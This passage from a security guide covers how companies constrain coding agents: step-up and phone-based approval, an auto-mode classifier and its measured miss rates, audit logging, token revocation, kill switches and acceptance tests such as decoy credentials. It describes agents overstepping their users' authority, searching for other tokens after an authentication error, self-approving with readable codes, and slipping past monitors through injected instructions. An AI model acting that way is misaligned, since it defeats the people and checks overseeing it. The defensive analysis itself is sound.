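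The protocol checks how and when the developer authenticated, but not what she agreed to. For the next five minutes, the new token could therefore pass the same check for a second reset or another sensitive request within its permissions. Bertocci and Campbell suggest that a program may keep its old token for routine calls and use the new one only where a service requires it. The broker should also discard the new token after the approved request.

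A malicious service could also abuse the protocol to trigger prompts, as Bertocci and Campbell warn. If an attacker took over the log server, the developer might get a login prompt each time the agent read a log. The broker should therefore accept challenges only for actions on the company's list and limit how many it passes on.

### Asking on a separate device

The developer may be away from her laptop when the agent needs approval. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a method, known as CIBA, in which the identity provider contacts the user on another device, often a phone. CIBA was designed for situations where the user may not control the device that starts the request, such as when a bank teller checks a customer's identity. An agent working in a virtual machine fits this pattern.

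1. The broker authenticates to the identity provider and asks it to contact the developer.
2. The provider returns an identifier for the request and an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example.
3. The provider sends a prompt to the developer's phone. She authenticates there and approves or refuses.
4. If she approves, the broker receives a token. Depending on the setup, it asks the provider repeatedly for the result, waits for a notice before collecting the token, or has the provider send the token directly.

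The broker has to present the request identifier to collect the token, after which the identifier stops working. If the developer doesn't respond in time, the request expires and the agent has to either continue without the reset or stop.

The prompt can include a binding message, which Fernandez and colleagues intend as a short code shown on both devices so the user can check that the codes match. People may approve without comparing the codes, as with the phone prompts that NIST no longer accepts. ConnectID (2026), an Australian digital identity service, instead requires the binding message to contain a readable statement of purpose.

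The program that starts the request supplies the binding message. If the agent started the request, it could describe a database reset as a routine test. The broker should therefore start the request and base the message on the action it is about to carry out.

CIBA also has an optional user code, a secret that the user must supply before the provider will send a prompt. This stops strangers from flooding the user's phone with prompts. The program must ask for the code each time and may not store it. But if the developer typed it into the agent's window, a manipulated agent could use it to send more prompts.

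### What a sound approval needs

A system that the agent doesn't control should show the developer the exact action and target. Showing only the command often isn't enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. For a database reset, the prompt should show which database will be reset and what will be erased. For code, the approval should cover a fingerprint of the exact version, so that the agent can't change the code afterwards.

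The approval should work only once and expire within minutes. Otherwise, the agent might reuse an approval meant for one database to act on another, or carry out the action after circumstances have changed. None of the three methods meets all these requirements by itself.

| Requirement | Click in the agent's window | Step-up challenge | CIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't approve its own request | Not guaranteed | Yes, if it can't use the browser and the second factor | Yes, if it can't use the phone or the account on it |
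| The person sees the exact action and target | Depends on the agent program | Only if the company adds them | Only if the company adds them |
| The approval works once | Depends on the settings | No, the new token may work again | The request does, but the token may work again |
| The approval expires soon | Depends on the settings | The service sets the time limit | The provider sets the time limit |

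To fill the gaps, the company can put the action in a structured permission request that the authorization server shows to the developer. The broker and the access proxy would then accept the resulting token for that action only.

### When the agent can supply the second factor

A second factor shows that a person is present only if the agent can't supply it. Many services send one-time codes by email or text message, and many people can read both on their laptops. Some password managers both store passwords and generate codes. An agent that can read these messages or use such a password manager can complete a login alone, and the service would record that the developer had passed multi-factor authentication.

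An agent that operates the developer's logged-in browser may not need an authentication code. If the approval page requires only a valid session and a click, the agent can click the button. If the page asks for a password, the browser may fill it in. A hardware key still requires a touch, but the developer may touch it out of habit.

An agent can also ask the developer for a code. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets a program request information from the user during a task. NIST warns that someone could use it to collect passwords or other sensitive information, and MCP's documentation advises against using it for that. The developer should enter codes only on the identity provider's page or her phone, never in the agent's window.

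The example developer's agent runs in a virtual machine, so it has no access to her browser, messages or password manager. Her phone is a separate device, but some phones show their messages and notifications on a paired laptop, where an agent running in her own account could read authentication codes.

### How auto mode's classifier works

In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic started making auto mode the default in August 2026. By 12 November, it was the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

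Reading files and editing the current project don't go through the classifier. It checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons more carefully about any action the first flags.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool output because it may contain injected instructions. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

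Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on the 52 overeager actions it had collected. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in return for far fewer interruptions.

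### How often people catch a dangerous command

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most requests are probably safe, so neither figure is an error rate. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people would catch.

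The testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

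The classifier also blocked all but six of the commands that the testers rejected, as well as 800 that they approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by clicking "approve", so a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. The study is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands among routine ones, but the example developer may miss them at a different rate.

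Anthropic also compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Why the classifier's miss rates differ

The classifier missed 11% of the commands in the study with testers but 17% of the 52 real cases. The study used commands that were clearly dangerous. In the real cases, an agent was trying to help its user and went too far, so the classifier also had to judge what the user had authorized. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to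 let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

The tests also took place months apart, and Anthropic improved the classifier in between. Chance may explain some of the gap too. A rate of 17% means about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The two results therefore don't show that the classifier improved.

The 17% is the more relevant figure for an agent that oversteps without an attacker. Neither figure measures how well the classifier resists someone trying to get past it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested this by running synthetic attacks against auto mode. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes, although Apollo had shared some of the attacks with Anthropic beforehand.

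Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that Simon Willison distrusts AI-based defences against prompt injection because they don't behave the same way every time, and prefers a sandbox with fixed limits. He also points out that auto mode's default rules let the agent install the packages a project lists, so the classifier wouldn't stop a compromised package. These are good reasons not to replace the virtual machine and the broker with the classifier, but the classifier can still catch harmful actions that those controls allow. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

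### Approval fatigue and MFA fatigue

In an MFA fatigue attack, someone who has stolen a password sends login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner approves one. NIST compares this to the consent fatigue that agents cause when they ask for permission too often. An attacker who manipulates an agent doesn't have to send repeated prompts, because the user is already in the habit of approving them during the agent's normal work.

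Anthropic's results fit this explanation. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. However, testers who got through that many prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, which could explain some of the drop.

Knowing the risks may not lead developers to review an agent's actions more closely. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among the others. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents. However, the answers are self-reported, and the sample was not meant to represent all developers.

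Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

### Would fewer prompts restore attention?

Many designers hope that people will read approval requests if there are fewer of them and each one matters. Some of Anthropic's data supports this. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

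*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea more directly. It had 113 participants who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. The first group decided whether to approve each action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overstepped. The third group wrote rules in advance that allowed, blocked or required approval for each kind of action.

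| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model filters the actions | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The user writes rules first | 11 | 67% | 40% |

The second group had fewer prompts, most of them about actions that overstepped, but its members blocked no more of those actions than the first group did. Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved most of the requests. Many of the actions were mild, and some people may have wanted the $12 insurance, so approving it doesn't prove that they weren't paying attention. The participants also weren't developers, and Yan added people to the third group after the random assignment. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about coding agents, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts make people more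 careful.

In Anthropic's study, testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session, before many prompts had built up. Adding a second reviewer may not help enough. If two people each missed 86% of such commands independently, both would miss the same command about 75% of the time.

None of these studies tested step-up authentication. A request on the developer's phone that names the database and the data to be erased may get more attention than another prompt in the agent's window. Approving it may also become a habit, like touching the hardware key. Until someone measures this, a company should use step-up authentication mainly to stop the agent from approving its own requests, and should not count on the developer to notice a bad one.

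Reducing the number of prompts is still worthwhile because it interrupts less work and gives people less reason to turn the checks off. The example developer approves the task's limits once at the start, and a colleague reviews the finished code. She has to authenticate again only if the agent asks for something extra, such as the other team's library or a database reset. If a wrong approval would do more damage than the company can accept, as with the live billing database, the company should block the action.

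## Logging, revoking and testing an agent's access

The example developer's agent now has its own identity, a narrow token and a short list of destinations. To judge whether these controls separate its access from hers, the company needs records of which one acted, a way to stop the agent without stopping her, and tests that try to break the limits.

### One push, logged two ways

Suppose the agent pushes a fix at 2:05 p.m. with the developer's own token. The code-hosting service might record this:

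```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-02T14:05:12Z",
  "user": "developer",
  "action": "push",
  "resource": "billing-app/fix-rounding",
  "result": "allowed"
}
```

The entry would look the same if she had typed the command herself. With a delegated token, which names both of them, the company can build a fuller entry:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-02T14:05:12Z",
  "user": "developer",
  "agent": "coding-agent-17",
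  "task": "rounding-bug",
  "device": "developer-laptop/agent-vm",
  "approval": "task grant, hardware key, 13:58",
  "token_id": "b71e",
  "action": "push",
  "resource": "billing-app/fix-rounding",
  "result": "allowed"
}
```

The code-hosting service can't fill in all of these fields by itself, so the company has to collect them from several systems.

| Field | What it shows | Where it comes from |
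|---|---|---|
| User | Whose authority the agent used | The token's `sub` claim |
| Agent | Which copy of the agent acted | The token's `act` claim |
| Task | Which piece of work the action belonged to | The developer's grant at the authorization server |
| Device | Which machine sent the request | The broker or access proxy |
| Approval | Who agreed, when and by what method | The authorization server |
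| Resource | What the agent tried to read or change | The service |
| Result | Whether the service allowed it | The service |

Refused requests need log entries too, because a run of refusals may be the earliest sign that someone has manipulated the agent. The OpenID Foundation also wants companies to log every time a server issues, exchanges or narrows a token, including the token's permissions and how long it is valid. An investigator can then check whether the agent should have been able to push code.

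A log entry that names no agent may still record an agent's action, because a service records only the developer's name when an agent uses her browser session. The foundation's members report that agents at some insurance companies decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, and the logs attribute those decisions to the adjusters. The agent field is therefore reliable only while the agent can't reach its user's credentials.

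### Joining the logs

An investigator who wants to know why the push happened has to follow it through several logs:

1. The code-hosting log shows the push and the token's identifier, `b71e`.
2. The authorization server's log shows that it issued this token to the broker at 2 p.m., for `coding-agent-17` and under the developer's grant.
3. The identity provider's log shows how she authenticated before she approved the grant.
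4. The agent's log shows her instruction, the commands that followed and their output.

In a JWT, the identifier is the `jti` claim. The company should log the identifier and never the token itself, since anyone who found a bearer token in a log could use it. Matching log entries by time alone is unreliable. If two systems' clocks differ by 30 seconds and the agent acts every two seconds, about 15 actions fall within the gap. The broker gets a new token every 15 minutes, so the task field is needed to connect an hour's work.

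OpenAI finds that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, so defenders have to work out why. To help explain the agent's actions, Codex can export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When security software on a computer flags something Codex did, an AI system at OpenAI reviews these records and assesses for the security team whether the agent behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something serious.

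The services' records are needed alongside the agent's own logs and explanations because they don't depend on the agent or its machine. A program that controls the agent's machine may be able to alter a log stored there. The log also covers only what passed through the agent program, so it wouldn't show a thief using a stolen token elsewhere. The model generates any later explanation of the agent's actions as it generates other text, so the explanation may be wrong.

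Galluzzo and Regenscheid require every component to keep tamper-resistant logs of token events. The company can make the agent's log more tamper-resistant by copying each entry to a separate system as the agent program writes it.

Logs may miss some traffic. The OpenID Foundation warns that an MCP connection can switch from ordinary web requests to WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way channel open. Monitoring tools that inspect only web requests miss everything sent after the switch, so the company should also log tool calls at the MCP server.

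### How long a revoked token keeps working

Revoking a token means cancelling it before it expires. If a service looks up each token with its issuer, the next request using the revoked token fails. If the service checks only the signature and expiry time, it cannot detect the cancellation. *Revoking Access*, an online guide to OAuth, explains that the company then has to wait for existing tokens to expire and refuse to issue new ones. A service that can store some data may instead receive a list of revoked token identifiers and check each token against it.

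Suppose the server issues a one-hour token and the security team decides to revoke it a moment later. An agent that sends one request every two seconds can still send 3,600 ÷ 2 = 1,800 requests before the token expires. If the team decides halfway through the hour, the agent can still send 900.

| How the service checks the token | Longest delay | Requests after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry, one-hour token | 60 minutes | 1,800 |
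| Signature and expiry, 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 450 |
| Asks the issuer and reuses the answer for a minute | 1 minute | 30 |
| Asks the issuer every time | Almost none | 0 or 1 |

These figures leave out the time before anyone decides to act. If the security team takes two hours to notice the misuse, the agent has already sent 3,600 requests, so the company needs good alerts as well as fast revocation.

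Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define a standard way for a program to ask the authorization server to cancel a token. It has some limits that matter in an emergency:

- A program can cancel only tokens that the server issued to it. The broker can cancel its own, but the security team needs an administrator's control at the server.
- Servers must support cancelling refresh tokens, but support for cancelling access tokens is only a recommendation.
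- Cancelling an access token may leave the refresh token working, and the program can then obtain another access token.
- The server reports success even for a token it doesn't recognize, so a mistyped token gets the same reply as a cancelled one.

The company should first revoke the developer's grant to the agent, so that the broker can't get new tokens, and then revoke the tokens already issued. It should then try one of those tokens at the service to confirm that it no longer works.

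Shutting off the broker stops the agent's requests at once, but it doesn't disable a token stolen from the broker or stop tests the agent has already started on the build server.

### Asking the issuer

Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, describes how a service can ask the authorization server about a token:

1. The service sends the token to the server and authenticates itself, so that strangers can't use the server to test guessed tokens.
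2. The server checks whether the token is genuine, current and not revoked.
3. If it is, the reply contains `"active": true` and may include the user, the program, the permissions and the token's identifier.
4. If not, the reply should contain only `"active": false`, with no reason.

Introspection adds traffic. If 200 agents each send a request every two seconds, the authorization server has to answer 100 queries a second. If services reuse each answer for a minute, and each agent uses one token at one service, the load falls to about three queries a second, but a revoked token may keep working for up to a minute. The company can compromise by using introspection for changes and checking only the signature for harmless reads. It also has to decide what services do when the authorization server is down. Refusing all requests is safer but stops everyone's work.

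### Sending the news to other services

With shared signals, the identity provider notifies services of a change without waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation published final versions of the Shared Signals Framework, which covers the delivery of such messages, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines many of them, in September 2025, according to Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*

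*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers "human or robotic users". It defines events that notify a service when a session ends, someone changes or deletes a credential, a laptop stops meeting company policy or a user's risk level rises. The receiving service decides what to do, so an event has no effect if the service ignores it.

An event can include both the time of the change and the time the sender created the message. In one of the specification's examples, the two times are 168 seconds apart. The numbers are only illustrative, but an agent sending a request every two seconds could send 84 in that time. Collecting events at intervals, instead of having the sender push them, adds further delay.

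A product could also conform to the draft CAEP profile without handling ended sessions, which a buyer may not expect. The July 2026 draft of *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) requires a product to handle only one of three uses: ended sessions, changed credentials or changes in a device's compliance.

The draft requires products to support events that identify an account by email address or by issuer and subject, but not events that identify a single session or token. If an event contains only the developer's email address, a service may end her sessions along with the agent's. If it contains the agent's identifier, the service has to look for that identifier in the `act` claim, because the delegated token's subject is the developer. The company should test how each service handles both kinds of event.

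### Why disabling the account may not be enough

When an administrator disables the developer's account, the identity provider refuses new logins, but other systems may keep accepting sessions and credentials they issued earlier. WorkOS's *How to implement OIDC back-channel logout, and why almost nobody has* describes the problem for web applications. If the company disables an account an hour after the user signs in through single sign-on, the application isn't notified, so the session it started can stay open. Back-channel logout, a standard since 2022, can end such sessions, but WorkOS, which sells login software, says almost nobody implements it.

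Disabling the example developer's account at the identity provider may also fail to cancel her 90-day token if the code-hosting service issued it directly. If she leaves ten days after creating the token, it could work for another 80 days. Her SSH keys and personal API tokens at other services may also keep working after her account is disabled.

Even tokens from the company's own server can be hard to find. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that one compromised login often has many access tokens, and that revoking them all may be technically impossible when services check tokens independently. They suggest that providers consider two proposed standards for faster revocation, both still drafts in December 2025.

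The OpenID Foundation recommends a kill switch that revokes one agent's identity without affecting its user or other agents. When only the agent has misbehaved, this is better than disabling the developer's account, because the developer can keep working and help find out what went wrong.

### Acceptance tests

The company should try to break these controls before it relies on them. The time limits below are examples, and each company has to set its own.

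| Test | Pass condition | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Plant one decoy credential in the developer's home folder and another in the repository | The agent can't read the one in the home folder, and any use of either raises an alarm within five minutes | That the agent would leave a real credential alone |
| Request another team's library without approval | The broker and the code-hosting service each refuse and log the request | That the agent does no harm in the billing repository |
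| Copy a live token from the broker to another computer | The copy fails there, while the original still works | That malware on the laptop can't use the token through the broker |
| Contact an unlisted website and an unlisted internal host | Every attempt fails and appears in the log | That data can't leave through a listed site |
| Repeat an approved database reset, then try the same approval on another database | Only the first reset goes through | That the developer read the request |
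| Revoke the agent's access while it sends a request every two seconds | The last success at every service comes within 60 seconds, and the developer can still work | That anyone would notice real misuse in time |

A script should run most of these tests, because an agent asked to contact a forbidden site may decline out of caution, and the tester then learns nothing about the firewall. Each test also needs a request that should succeed, because a disconnected virtual machine would pass any test that only checks whether requests are blocked.

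A test can pass for the wrong reason. The tester has to use the copied token within its 15-minute lifetime, or the service may refuse it only because it has expired. The request for the library should be one that both the developer and the agent have permission to make, so that only the task's limits can stop it. To test the code-hosting service, the tester has to send the request directly to it with the broker's token, since the broker would otherwise block the request first. The network test should run from both the build server and the virtual machine and include a name lookup.

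A decoy credential looks real but grants no access, and any attempt to use it alerts the security team. Reading the file that contains the decoy doesn't trigger this alert but is enough to send the contents to the model's provider, so the company has to monitor the file separately. In the agent's own repository, the test covers only attempts to use the decoy, because the agent may have a good reason to open files there. Someone should also use each decoy deliberately to check that the alert works.

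The decoy test does require running the agent, and it should give the agent a reason to look for credentials. The tester can let the agent's token expire partway through a task, since an authentication error led one of Anthropic's agents to search for other tokens. The tester can also put an instruction to collect credentials in a bug report. Because the model's behaviour varies, one run proves little. Even if the agent never uses the decoy in 20 runs, it could plausibly use it in as many as 14% of runs over the long term.

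For the revocation test, a 60-second limit means that no more than 30 requests should succeed after the decision to revoke access. The tester should include every service the agent can use, since the agent keeps some access until the slowest service revokes it.

The company should repeat the tests whenever it changes the agent, the broker or the network rules. Galluzzo and Regenscheid also recommend regular access reviews and red team exercises, in which testers behave like attackers and may try things that aren't on the list.

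### When the developer changes role or leaves

If the developer moves to another team, her agent should lose access to the billing repository at the same time she does. The authorization server will apply her new permissions to the next token, but the current token may still contain her old permissions. The company should revoke her open grants on the day she moves. A colleague who takes over the agent should approve a new grant, because the old one records the developer's authority.

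When she leaves the company, the order of the steps matters:

1. Stop the agent's running tasks, including tests and scheduled jobs on other machines.
2. Cancel the agent's grants and tokens, so that it can't obtain new ones.
3. Disable the developer's account and end her sessions.
4. Cancel whatever other services issued to her, such as the code-hosting token, API tokens and SSH keys.
5. Delete the agent's identity from the company directory and connected services, and give its unfinished work to a new owner.
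6. Try the old credentials to confirm that they fail.

The fifth step is separate from revocation because, as South explains, an agent with no valid tokens may still have its registration and its place on access lists, which someone could later use to restore its access. The SCIM standard has a delete operation that could remove the agent's identity, but the extension that covers agents was still experimental in October 2025. The company should keep the agent's logs after deleting its identity and never give the same identifier to another agent.

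### Agents that run overnight

An agent may also keep working after the developer goes home. In the example, the broker's authority ends at 3 p.m., so an overnight task needs its own grant. A token that lasts until morning is an easy way to provide one, but the OpenID Foundation's members have seen companies store four-month tokens for agents, which are almost permanent keys.

A better overnight grant has a fixed end time and narrower permissions than a daytime one, and the broker still renews short-lived tokens under it. An agent sending a request every two seconds from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. could send 25,200 requests. South suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time. A cap of 2,000 requests would stop this agent after about 67 minutes of continuous activity.

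Requests that need the developer's approval should wait until morning, since someone woken by a prompt is unlikely to read it carefully. Somebody on duty should be able to use the kill switch. If nobody is available to do so, the company should limit the agent to work that staff can undo the next day.

### Employee privacy

Detailed logs of an agent are also records of the person using it. Prompts may mention a colleague's performance or the developer's health, and their timestamps show when she works and takes breaks. South describes a tension between accountability and privacy, because the records auditors use to trace an agent's actions across systems can also form a detailed profile of its user. Cryptographic methods can prove that an agent has permission without revealing its identity, but South considers combining them with existing identity standards and legal requirements a significant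 challenge.

The company can reduce the intrusion by storing the log fields separately from the prompts. The fields usually show whether the agent or the developer acted, so the security team can search them routinely. The team would open the prompts only for a specific investigation, with a second person's approval, and would delete them sooner than the fields.

Codex has a setting that controls whether it exports prompts, and OpenAI's sample configuration turns it on. Without prompts, investigators may see that an agent deleted a branch but not whether the developer asked it to. Leaving prompts out can also hurt the developer, since a prompt might be the evidence that clears her.

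The company should tell developers what it records, who can read the logs and how long it keeps them. It should also rule out using the logs to measure their performance, or developers may move their work to personal accounts that the company can't see. Laws on monitoring employees differ between countries, so the company needs legal advice before it turns on prompt logging.

Running the agent in a virtual machine also lets the company record every command run inside it without recording what the developer does in her own browser.
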